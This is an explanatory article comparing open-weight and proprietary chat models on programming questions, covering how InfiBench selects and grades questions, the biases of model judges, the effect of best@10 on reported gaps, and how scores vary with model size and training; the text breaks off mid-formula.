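# Comparing open-weight and proprietary chat models on technical questions: answer quality, working code and the size of the gap

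## Open-weight models, proprietary models and technical questions

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The maker of a proprietary model keeps its parameters private, so other people can use it only through an app or an API (an interface that lets a program send text to the maker's servers and get an answer back). ChatGPT runs on proprietary models. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, is a well-known open-weight model. Programmers use both kinds to write code, find errors and look things up. Researchers compare them by putting the same technical questions to each, grading the answers and running the code in them.

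Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it offline, keep confidential code off other companies' servers, train it further and go on using the same version for years. The customer of a proprietary model gives up most of these advantages, usually in exchange for better answers. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models are generally less capable than the best closed ones. The size of the gap depends on the year, the size of the model and, to a surprising degree, how the researcher measures it.

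### Parameters, base models and chat models

A language model has an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and a very large set of numbers used in those calculations, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The training software has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) did this over 2 trillion tokens.

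The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size; 7B means seven billion. The count also indicates roughly what hardware a model needs. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 7B model fills 14 gigabytes of memory and a 70B model fills 140. Rounding each parameter to four bits cuts that to a quarter but loses some accuracy. Microsoft did this with its smallest Phi-3 model, which has 3.8B parameters, and ran it on an iPhone 14 with no network connection. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the model took up about 1.8 gigabytes and produced more than 12 tokens a second.

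Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is at the other extreme, with 3 trillion parameters according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at four bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, so few people own machines that can run a model this large, although anyone is allowed to.

Many recent models also have two sizes, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816B parameters in total and 42B active. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much computation each token takes.

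Training on raw text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a programming question, it may answer or add a second question, since many web pages are lists of questions. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. To make the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's researchers first trained the base model on example conversations. Then they collected human judgements of which of two answers was better, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and adjusted the chat model towards answers that the second model rated highly.

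Code Llama is a programming version of Llama 2. Because professional programmers are an expensive source of training examples, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, used models to generate some and ran the code to check it. Llama 2 70B wrote 62,000 interview-style questions, about 52,000 of them distinct. For each one, Code Llama 7B wrote tests and ten candidate solutions, and the researchers kept the first solution that passed. This gave them roughly 14,000 questions with working answers.

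According to Touvron and colleagues, several publicly released models had matched closed base models such as GPT-3 before Llama 2, but none could replace a finished product like ChatGPT, whose maker had put heavy effort into the second stage of training. A comparison therefore has to state which version of each model it tested.

### Downloading a model and calling an API

A model is open-weight if someone other than its maker can run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* makes the same distinction, defining the class as releases that make the core parameters public. Users who download a model hold its parameters and decide what to do with them, whereas when they use a model through its maker's API, the maker decides which version answers, what it costs and how long it stays available. Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, because hosting companies run the models and sell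 access through their own APIs.

An API can also run more than the model itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that its scores for Claude Fable 5, a proprietary model from Anthropic, are for a deployed system with fallbacks. Meta, by contrast, recommends that people who deploy Muse Spark Open add guardrails themselves. Some tests give every model a harness, which is software that lets it run code, read the errors and try again, so the scores partly reflect the harness.

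### Open weights and open source

Many papers call Llama 2 and models like it "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI more strictly than these papers do. The licence must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the law forbids sharing may stay private if the developer describes it in detail.

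Open-weight releases often include only the first of those items. Meta described the training text of Llama 2 as "a new mix of publicly available online data", which is not enough information for anyone to rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tried the definition out on existing systems, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Phi-2 (the predecessor of Phi-3) did not. It adds that these results are not certifications. In 2026, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition asks for.

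Open-weight models can also come with restrictive licences. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes the licence for Muse Spark Open. Products built on the model must display "Built with Muse", companies that make more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and every user must accept an acceptable-use policy. The same terms cover the model's outputs. Lambert expects many users to ignore these terms, and thinks that licences have not so far decided which models people adopt.

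The missing training data is probably the bigger problem for anyone comparing answers. Without a record of that data, outsiders cannot rule out contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training text. Proprietary models have the same problem.

### The models compared

Much of the published evidence on technical questions concerns five families of models from 2022 to 2024.

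| Family | Maker | Parameter counts | Released | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | never published | November 2022, in ChatGPT | proprietary |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | never published | March 2023 | proprietary |
| Llama 2 chat | Meta | 7B, 13B, 70B | July 2023 | open weights |
| Code Llama | Meta | 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | August 2023 (70B some months later) | open weights |
| Phi-3 | Microsoft | 3.8B, 7B, 14B | April 2024 | open weights |

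Meta also trained a 34B version of Llama 2 but held it back because there wasn't enough time to test it for harmful behaviour. Code Llama is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens, or a trillion for the 70B model, about 85% of them code. It comes as a base model, a version specialised for Python, and a chat version called Instruct.

With Phi-3, Microsoft tried to improve small models through better training data. It filtered web text heavily and added text written by other language models. The team gives the result of a football match as an example of what to remove, because it is useful to a frontier model but takes up capacity that a small model could use for reasoning.

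In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety, so nobody can place GPT-4 on a chart of quality against size. *InfiBench* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which tests over 100 models on programming questions, puts a question mark in the size column for GPT-4 and draws the proprietary models as lines across its chart. It also lists three separate GPT-4 models, dating from June 2023 to May 2024, and "GPT-4" in a paper's title can mean any of them.

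By December 2026 all of these models are old, and the frontier models, meaning the most capable ones publicly available at a given date, have changed many times. On 3 December 2026 the leading proprietary model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic had released the model on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

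A different model leads on other tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. They also called it bad at software engineering, which matters for programming questions.

The open-weight leader on Raschka's date was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot announced it on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so strictly speaking it was proprietary for its first twelve days. The best American open-weight model was Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. Six weeks before that, Lambert had given the title to Muse Spark Open.

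### Four kinds of technical question

Technical questions are the kind that programmers post on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website. Li and colleagues selected 234 of these questions, covering 15 programming languages, for InfiBench and had specialists sort them into four types.

**Writing code** made up about 30% of the questions. Rozière and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to use Bash, a language for typing commands to a computer, to list all the text files in a folder that have changed in the last month. Code Llama answers with a one-line command and explains each part. The command looks back exactly thirty days, which only approximates a month.

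**Finding a bug** accounted for 27%. In a simple case, the user pastes in an error message and a function that averages a list of numbers but crashes when the list is empty. A good answer identifies the division by zero and fixes it.

**Fixing a configuration** came to 16%. One InfiBench question asks how to enable a set of developer tools in the 2021.2 version of IntelliJ, a program for writing software. The user's code may be sound. The answer is a menu setting, which may be right for only some versions of the program.

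**Explaining a concept** made up the remaining 27%. For example, a user might ask how a process differs from a thread, which are two ways a computer runs tasks side by side. The answer is prose and may contain no code to run.

Many real questions belong to more than one of these kinds. In one InfiBench question, a user wanted to style only the direct children of a page element with Tailwind, a toolkit for designing web pages. GPT-4 replied that Tailwind had no direct way to do this and offered a workaround in code. Tailwind 3.1 does have a direct way, so the main error was factual, and running the code would not have revealed it.

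### Three ways to state a gap

Studies most often measure answer quality with a quality score, the share of available points that a model's answers earn under a stated grading rule. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model (a model judge). Where tests decide whether code is correct, researchers usually report pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with a single attempt. InfiBench uses best@10, which samples ten answers to each question and counts only the best. A model that is right one time in ten can do well on best@10 and badly on pass@1, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

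A gap can also be a difference in execution rate, the share of answers whose code runs to the end without an error. This rate covers only answers that contain code, and it does not measure whether the result is right.

Lag measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in time. If a proprietary model first reached a score *s* on date *P(s)*, and an open-weight model first reached it on date *O(s)*, the lag at that score is *O(s) − P(s)*. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. This excludes unreleased models, so the proprietary laboratories may have been further ahead. Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at 8 points on its index, or four months.

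An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a proprietary model and an open-weight model each receive 100 requests for a short Python program, and a grader awards each answer up to 10 points. The models answer equally well, except that the open-weight model leaves out the line that loads a library in 30 programs that would otherwise run. The grader treats this as a slip and deducts one point each time, so the open-weight model loses 30 points out of 1,000, but none of those 30 programs runs. Suppose also that the open-weight model came out on 1 June 2026, two months after proprietary models first reached its quality score and 18 months after they first reached its execution rate.

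| Measure | Proprietary model | Open-weight model | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 85% | 82% | 3 points | 2 months |
| Execution rate | 95% | 65% | 30 points | 18 months |

The lag depends on both the gap in points and how fast the proprietary models were improving. If their quality scores had risen more slowly, the same 3-point gap could have meant a lag of a year.

A programmer who reads each answer before using it would add the missing line in a few seconds and might fairly consider the two models equal, but an automatic system that uses the answers unchecked would have 35 failures instead of 5.

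## Choosing the questions and grading the answers

Two correct answers to a technical question can share hardly any words or code, so anyone who wants to score quality has to decide in advance what earns points. InfiBench, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, is a good example because its makers published the questions, the grading rules and the raw answers of the models they tested. Its scores are now out of date, but newer benchmarks face the same grading problem.

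### From 23.5 million questions to 234

Li and colleagues began with every question on Stack Overflow up to 14 June 2023, about 23.5 million. They wanted reliable answers to grade against, so they kept only questions with an officially accepted answer and at least three answers with positive votes. About 1.09 million questions passed. They then favoured popular, fairly recent questions by requiring more views the longer a question had been online, which left 17,402.

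The researchers then used the site's tags to identify each question's programming language, and dropped six languages that describe data or serve one narrow purpose, such as JSON and SQL. Of the remaining 13,854 questions, 40% concerned front-end work (the part of a website that runs in the browser) and barely 1% concerned IT operations. To get a more even mix, they set a quota for each area, guided by a study of developers' needs at their own organisation, and raised the languages with the fewest questions to about ten each. The quotas totalled 270 questions.

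Five experts, one for each area, picked the questions from a random pool about twice as large. They rewrote each question as a short instruction like those people type into a chatbot, which also makes a memorized answer less useful. They also wrote a grading rule for each question. A trial run on more than 30 models exposed faulty rules, and the team cut 36 questions, including all those on Kotlin, Swift and VBA, leaving 234.

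These filters limit what readers can conclude from a high score. Every question already had several answers that Stack Overflow's users liked, so InfiBench contains no problems that those users couldn't solve, and probably little about obscure software. It also contains nothing about companies' private code, which many programmers need help with.

Newer question sets come closer to everyday use. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 500 examples each from Chatbot Arena, Copilot Arena and EDIT-Bench. On the Chatbot Arena website, users type a question, see answers from two models and vote for one. Copilot Arena users choose between two code completions inside a code editor, and EDIT-Bench users choose between two edits to code they have highlighted. The Chatbot Arena examples cover 57 programming languages. No expert wrote grading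 rules for any of these questions, so the user's choice is the only judgment of the answers. Two other recent sets are SimpleDevQA, a test of development knowledge in *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), and the benchmark in *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), which has questions about whole code repositories.

### How InfiBench awards points

For each InfiBench question, the expert chose one or more of four grading methods. A program then uses those methods to grade the answers, with no person or language model involved.

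| Method | Share of questions | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 57% | the answer contains words or patterns that the expert listed |
| Unit tests | 19% | the code in the answer gives the right outputs |
| Blank filling | 12% | the model fills the gaps in a set sentence or piece of code correctly |
| Text similarity | 12% | the wording overlaps with a reference answer |

The unrounded shares add up to a little over 100% because some questions use two methods. These shares, and those of the four question types, correspond to whole numbers of questions only in the 270-question draft, so they may be slightly off for the final 234.

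Each question is worth one point. If an expert gives four keywords weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the weights add up to 5, so the heaviest keyword is worth 2/5 of a point (0.4) and each of the others is worth 0.2. An answer that contains the heaviest keyword and one other earns 0.6 points. The quality score is the total points divided by 234, so this answer adds about 0.26 percentage points to it.

Keyword matching is fast and costs little to run, but it only checks whether certain words appear in an answer. For one PHP question, the words "redirect", "route" and "login" are worth a third of a point each. A wrong answer could easily contain all three, and a right answer could lose a third of a point by leaving one out.

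Unit tests are small programs that run code on known inputs and check the results. One Python question asks for a function that turns a Google Drive sharing link into a download link. The grading program takes the longest block of code in the model's answer and runs it on two links. Passing such a test is much better evidence than matching a keyword, but unit tests work only when the answer is code, and the expert has to specify details such as the function's name so that the tests can call it.

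Blank-filling questions require the model to repeat a template and fill in its gaps. One question, about buttons in the Dart language, has five gaps worth 0.2 points each. GPT-4's opening paragraph deserved the full point, but GPT-4 then added more text, against the instructions. The extra text interfered with the program that extracts the answers, so the reply scored 0.2, although it would have been just as useful to a programmer.

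Text similarity uses ROUGE, a measure of shared wording developed for grading summaries and translations. The expert sets a scoring range for each question. In one case, a ROUGE score of 0.30 or less earns nothing, 0.51 or more earns the full point, and credit rises linearly in between, so an answer at 0.40 earns (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.51 − 0.30), or about 0.48. Text similarity is probably the weakest of the four methods. According to *InfiCoder-Eval* (2024), the first version of the InfiBench paper, similarity scores often failed to separate one model's answers from another's because correct answers took so many forms. The team removed seven questions for this reason. It also dropped Kotlin, Swift and VBA because more than half of the questions in those languages had the same problem.

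Li and colleagues also ran the original human answers from Stack Overflow through the grading program. On keyword questions, the accepted answers earned 68% of the points. Some may have been out of date or fitted the original question better than the rewritten one, but much of the shortfall probably comes from correct answers that used other words. On unit tests, the accepted answers earned 6%, presumably because people had written them for readers rather than as functions that a test could call.

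### Experts, multiple choice and votes

An expert who reads the whole answer can recognise a correct solution that nobody anticipated, but grading this way takes a lot of work. For InfiBench, with ten answers per question from every model, experts would have to read more than 234,000 answers.

Experts also disagree with each other, at least where quality is partly a matter of taste. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people had rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described the change, and all six gave the same rating to only 8.5% of the messages. People reading someone else's coding chat often can't tell which answer the user wanted. Mittal and colleagues tested this on only 30 examples, and the majority of their annotators chose the same answer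 as the original user 70% of the time.

A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. But the format changes the task, because the model chooses from a list that includes the correct answer, and people asking a chatbot for help rarely provide such a list. With four options, a random guess is also right a quarter of the time.

Votes between two answers are easy to collect, and they come from people with a real problem to solve. Enough votes will produce a ranking of models. But a vote shows only which answer someone preferred. Both answers may be wrong, and the voter may not have run the code.

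The remaining option is to use model judges, which assess the whole answer as an expert would and cost far less. *Never Come Up Empty* (2025), a paper on answering developers' questions, is a typical example. GPT-4o gave each answer one score from 1 to 10 that combined helpfulness, technical correctness and level of detail. As a check, two experienced programmers rated a sample of 54 answer pairs. The agreement was moderate, even after the researchers reduced the judge's scores to two categories, roughly good and bad.

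### Testing the grading rules against a model judge

Li and colleagues tested whether their rules or GPT-4o came closer to expert opinion. They drew 100 questions at random and, for each one, took answers from two of three models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Codestral, an open-weight model with 22B parameters. The experts did not know which model had written which answer, and judged either that the first was better, that the second was better, that both were good, or that both were bad.

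The researchers converted InfiBench's scores into the same verdicts. If two answers' scores differed by more than 0.2 points, the higher-scoring answer won. Otherwise, the pair counted as good if the better answer scored above 0.5, and as bad if not. GPT-4o judged every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the researchers recorded a preference only when it chose the same answer both times.

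| Cases | InfiBench agreed with the experts | GPT-4o agreed with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides picked a winner | 40 of 47 (85.1%) | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Experts called both answers good | 10 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| Experts called both answers bad | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All pairs | 56 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The paper gives the percentages in the top row as its main result. They favour InfiBench, but the sample is small, and four more agreements in its 45 cases would have put GPT-4o ahead. The experts had also written InfiBench's grading rules. This helped in that they knew the questions well, but they were likely to value the same things in an answer that they had written into the rules, so an independent panel would have made a fairer test.

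GPT-4o misjudged all twelve pairs in which neither answer was good, picking a winner in nine and calling both answers good in three. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more likely than their own rules to be misled by long, helpful-sounding answers with invented content. Their rules check for the concepts that a useful answer needs.

InfiBench had the opposite weakness. When the experts thought both answers were good, its rules still scored one higher in 21 of 34 pairs, because the matching is rigid and one correct answer contained the listed words while the other did not. A comparison that relies on these rules can therefore show a difference between two models where an expert would see none.

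GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of December 2026, but He et al. found that newer models were not consistently better than the best judges from earlier studies, such as GPT-4. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on rating code summaries, commit messages and code readability. For a human baseline, they held out one rater at a time and measured how well that person agreed with the rest of the panel. The earlier judges fell short of this baseline overall.

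These tasks are largely about taste, though, and a stronger model should help more when the question has a right answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that it does. Across eleven open-weight models, those that were better at solving short programming problems also tended to be better at picking the correct one of two solutions (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match).

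### What sways a model judge

In the coding chats that Mittal and colleagues studied, model judges tended to favour longer explanations of code, while the users preferred shorter ones. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on general questions, where ten of the twelve judges they tested chose the longer answer more often than human annotators did.

A longer answer may be a better one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding answers with filler. Two Gemini models and a Llama model tended to choose the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the original. All four usually chose a complete answer over a cut-off one, so they could also distinguish better answers from worse ones. The preference for padding matters for any comparison in which one model writes more than the other.

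Models used as judges often change their verdict when the two answers they are comparing are swapped. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight families did so in 55.4% of cases on general prompts. Judges trained specially for the job can be just as unstable. On Mittal and colleagues' coding chats, one of these, Atla Selene 1, matched the user's choice in 67% of the verdicts that stayed the same after a swap, the highest share of any judge. Its accuracy over all the chats was 24%, largely because so many of its verdicts changed. The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the answers, and record a tie when the verdict changes. This removes the bias but leaves many comparisons without a winner.

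In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave three model judges pairs of code samples, one good and one bad, and changed only a short note about each sample. Notes such as "generated by your own model family" or "a refined revision" shifted the verdicts. The largest shift for the GPT-based judge came from a note that one answer had rich formatting and entertaining trivia, which cut its accuracy at picking the better unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Hiding the models' names from the judge is an easy precaution.

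The most worrying bias in a comparison of open-weight and proprietary models is a judge model's tendency to give higher scores to models from its own family. If a GPT model grades GPT-4 against Llama 2, some of the gap in scores may come from the grader.

This preference is hard to measure, since a judge from the Qwen family may favour Qwen's answers because they are better, as they were on average in Awuni and colleagues' test. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons when a Qwen model judged them and 54.4% when models from the other families did, with ties counted as half a win. All four families scored higher with a judge from their own family, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma). Familiarity may explain part of this, since text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict.

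The evidence that judges favor their own model family is not entirely consistent. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. If that pattern holds more widely, a proprietary judge would tend to exaggerate the proprietary lead, and an open-weight judge would do nothing to offset it. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in newer models too, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and answer quality did not explain it.

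On programming questions, running the code can show how much of a model's preference for its own solutions is justified. Chen and colleagues used problems with unit tests and looked at pairs in which only one of the two solutions was correct. When a large model preferred its own solution, that solution was usually the correct one. But when their own solution was wrong, large models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B still preferred it roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Having the judge reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this error.

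Tests also make it possible to put a number on a judge's leniency. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), define a bias coefficient for a judge on *n* programs:

*bias* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*J*ᵢ − *O*ᵢ)

Here *J*ᵢ is 1 if the judge marks program *i* correct and 0 if not, and *O*ᵢ is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if not. If 60 of 100 programs pass and the judge marks 75 correct, the coefficient is 0.15. An inaccurate judge can still have a coefficient of zero, because marking ten broken programs correct cancels out marking ten working ones incorrect.

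Calculating the coefficient separately for each model's code is useful because a judge's leniency affects the gap only if it differs between the models. If a judge had a coefficient of 0.20 on a proprietary model's programs and 0.05 on an open-weight model's, its scores would show a gap 15 points larger than the tests do.

### Why best@10 flatters a model

InfiBench's main score, best@10, uses the best of ten answers to each question. GPT-4 scored 70.6% on this measure, but its individual answers averaged about 57%, and taking the best of a hundred answers raised its score to 79.8%.

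Someone who asks a question once can expect the average, because they have no grading program to pick the best of ten answers. Best@10 is closer to the experience of a programmer who can test each answer and ask again until one works, though it doesn't count the time spent on the failures.

It also distorts the gap between models. Suppose each answer to a question is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

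| Chance that a single answer is correct | Single-answer gap | Chance that at least one of ten is correct | Best@10 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 30 points | almost 100% and 97% | 3 points |
| 10% and 1% | 9 points | 65% and 10% | 56 points |

Using best@10 nearly eliminates a large gap on questions that are fairly easy for both models, but it can make a small gap very large on hard questions.

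Real answers from one model resemble each other more than this calculation assumes, so the actual distortion is smaller. Its size depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Li and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.2 because it is closer to ordinary use. At 1.0 the answers varied more, and GPT-4's best@10 rose from 70.6% to 76.2%. A formula therefore can't convert a best@10 gap into a single-answer gap. Someone would have to grade the answers one by one, which is possible for InfiBench because the raw answers are public.

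## Answer quality across model sizes

The InfiBench scores that Li and colleagues published in 2024 show in detail how far open-weight models then trailed GPT-4 on technical questions. Llama 2 is a good first comparison because Meta trained every size on the same data, so differences between the sizes should come mostly from size.

| Model | Parameters | InfiBench score (best@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 7B | 36.1% |
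| Llama 2 chat | 13B | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 chat | 70B | 39.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | never published | 56.5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | never published | 70.6% |

The largest version of Llama 2 scored about three points higher than the smallest, which has a tenth as many parameters, and that difference may not exceed sampling error. The largest version scored 17 points below GPT-3.5 and 31 below GPT-4. For comparison, the highest-voted Stack Overflow answers scored 56.3% under the same rules, and the best of up to ten human answers to each question scored 65.2%.

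The 13B chat model unexpectedly did worse overall than the 7B chat model. It was better at explaining concepts (42.9% against 39.2%) but much worse at writing code (27.5% against 35.5%). Among the base models, the 13B scored higher than the 7B (24.5% against 22.4%). The chat training or chance probably explains the 13B chat model's lower score.

### Where Llama 2 lost its points

Li and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels based on how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had answered them. The last column below shows the gap at each level multiplied by that level's share of the questions, so the column adds up to the overall gap of 31.3 points.

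| Level | Questions | Which questions | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Points of the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | GPT-3.5 averages at least half a point | 92.3% | 57.0% | 14.1 |
| 2 | 55 | of the rest, GPT-4 averages at least half a point | 92.5% | 38.0% | 12.8 |
| 3 | 44 | of the rest, GPT-4 earns half a point at least once in ten tries at temperature 1.0 | 51.9% | 33.7% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 18 | of the rest, GPT-4 earns something at least once in 100 tries | 31.9% | 8.0% | 1.8 |
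| 5 | 24 | GPT-4 earns nothing in 100 tries | 0.0% | 7.6% | −0.8 |

Nearly 27 of the 31 points come from the two easiest levels. Llama 2 70B fell behind mainly on questions that GPT-4 answered reliably, and much less on the hard ones.

Some of this pattern follows from how the levels are defined. Level 2 contains exactly the questions that GPT-4 got right and GPT-3.5 got wrong, so GPT-4 is bound to score well there, and it has to score zero at level 5. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, is a fairer comparison because it was not used to set the levels. The pattern still holds for this model, which beat Llama 2 70B by 24.6 points overall, with 20.5 of those points coming from levels 1 and 2.

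The gap also varied by type of question.

| Question type | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 75.2% | 64.9% | 35.7% |
| Finding a bug | 69.7% | 48.5% | 42.9% |
| Fixing a configuration | 66.6% | 49.6% | 36.1% |
| Explaining a concept | 68.6% | 59.5% | 42.6% |

Llama 2 trailed GPT-4 by about 40 points on writing code and by 26 to 31 points on the other three types. It came within six points of GPT-3.5 on finding bugs, where GPT-3.5 was itself weak.

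The grading methods may exaggerate the difference between question types. A vague answer can still get some points for keywords, while code that fails its unit tests usually gets none. On the questions that InfiBench grades with unit tests, Llama 2 70B scored 34.4% and GPT-4 scored 76.0%.

### Small models that beat Llama 2 70B

Many small open-weight models did better than Llama 2 70B, which suggests that size is not the main thing holding open-weight models back. DeepSeek Coder, a family of programming models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a chat model with only 1.3B parameters. It scored 41.3%, two points above Llama 2 70B, which is 54 times its size.

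Models of the same size also differed widely. Among chat models with about 7B parameters, scores ranged from 27.5% for Baichuan2 to 53.3% for the 6.7B DeepSeek Coder. That 26-point range is eight times the gain from a tenfold increase in Llama 2's size.

The best open-weight models came fairly close to GPT-4. Codestral (22B parameters) and DeepSeek Coder (33B) both scored 63.0%, well above GPT-3.5. DeepSeek Coder V2, which came out after the first release of InfiBench, scored 65.5%. It has 236B parameters and uses 21B of them for each token.

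On InfiBench, DeepSeek Coder V2 scored 5.1 points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but only 0.7 below GPT-4o, from May 2024. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lower score than the earlier GPT-4 to small fluctuations between versions.

DeepSeek Coder V2 had nearly caught up with the older GPT-4 on writing code, scoring 74.8% to GPT-4's 75.2%. It trailed by 6 points on finding bugs, 7 on fixing configurations and 9 on explaining concepts. Someone who asked both models about a broken installation would probably have noticed a gap that programming exercises alone would not have shown.

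### What code training and chat training add

Code Llama is Llama 2 with further training on code, so comparing the two shows what that training contributes. The table gives the InfiBench scores of both families before and after chat training.

| Size | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat | Code Llama base | Code Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22.4% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 13B | 24.5% | 32.3% | 41.7% | 46.4% |
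| 34B | not released | not released | 47.4% | 50.5% |
| 70B | 37.7% | 39.3% | 40.6% | 42.8% |

Extra training on code raised the base model's score by 15 points at 7B and 17 points at 13B, but by only 3 points at 70B. A 13B model with this training beat a 70B model without it.

Chat training also helped most models. It added 14 points to the smallest Llama 2 but less than two to the largest, and it lowered the score of the smallest Code Llama. Part of the gain has little to do with programming, because Li and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, so a base model could lose points by continuing the question instead of answering it.

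The quality of the chat training seems to matter more than whether a model has had any. Before chat training, the 33B DeepSeek Coder scored 38.8%, almost nine points below the 34B Code Llama. After chat training, it scored 63.0%, more than twelve points above Meta's chat version of Code Llama 34B. Another chat version of Code Llama 34B, trained by the software company Phind, scored 59.0%, against 50.5% for Meta's. Both started from the same base model, so the extra points must come from the later training. Li and colleagues added 14 points to Code Llama 13B by fine-tuning it on Stack Overflow data.

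More training on code does not always help with questions about code. Meta's Python versions of Code Llama did better than the base versions on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems graded by automated tests. At 7B, the HumanEval score rose from 33.5% to 38.4%, but the InfiBench score fell from 37.6% to 32.9%. At 34B, the Python version scored four points lower on InfiBench than the base version, and at the other two sizes the change was under half a point. Most InfiBench questions are about other languages, and many don't ask for a program, so specialising in Python exercises helps less there.

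### Did open models stop improving at 40B?

Li and colleagues concluded more generally that open-weight models "scale well only within 40B". They took the best models at each size, fitted one line to the scores of the general models and another to those of the code models, and extended both lines to larger sizes. Each line has a steep segment for smaller models and a much flatter one for larger ones. Open-weight models would have caught up with GPT-4 at around 50B parameters if the steep segment had continued, but on the flat segment they might need more than 300B.

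This would be a large change. Suppose the two segments meet at 40B and the score rises by a fixed number of points per doubling of size within each. Going from 40B to 50B is 0.32 doublings, and going from 40B to 300B is 2.9. Covering the same distance to GPT-4 would then take about nine times as many doublings, so each doubling beyond 40B would add about a ninth as many points as a doubling below it.

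The best large models scored below the best medium-sized ones. Among models with more than 40B parameters, Li and colleagues list Qwen2 72B at 58.4%, DeepSeek LLM 67B at 57.4%, Mixtral (46.7B) at 55.6%, Qwen1.5 110B at 55.4% and Llama 3 70B at 52.7%. Codestral, which has 22B parameters, scored higher than all of them.

But Codestral and DeepSeek Coder are code models, while those five are general models. Li and colleagues mention as a possible explanation that nobody had yet released a strong, very large open model trained mainly on code. Code training raised the scores of the smaller Llama 2 models by 15 points or more, so it could easily account for a five-point gap.

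A better test compares models from the same family on either side of 40B.

| Family | Below 40B | Above 40B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 32.3% (13B) | 39.3% (70B) | +7.0 |
| Qwen chat | 43.5% (14B) | 53.0% (72B) | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek LLM chat | 36.8% (7B) | 57.4% (67B) | +20.7 |
| Code Llama Instruct | 50.5% (34B) | 42.8% (70B) | −7.6 |

Three of the four families kept improving. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has enough sizes to check for a bend. The gain per doubling between sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, with scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, is:

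*gain per doubling* = (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / log₂(*n*₂/*n*₁)

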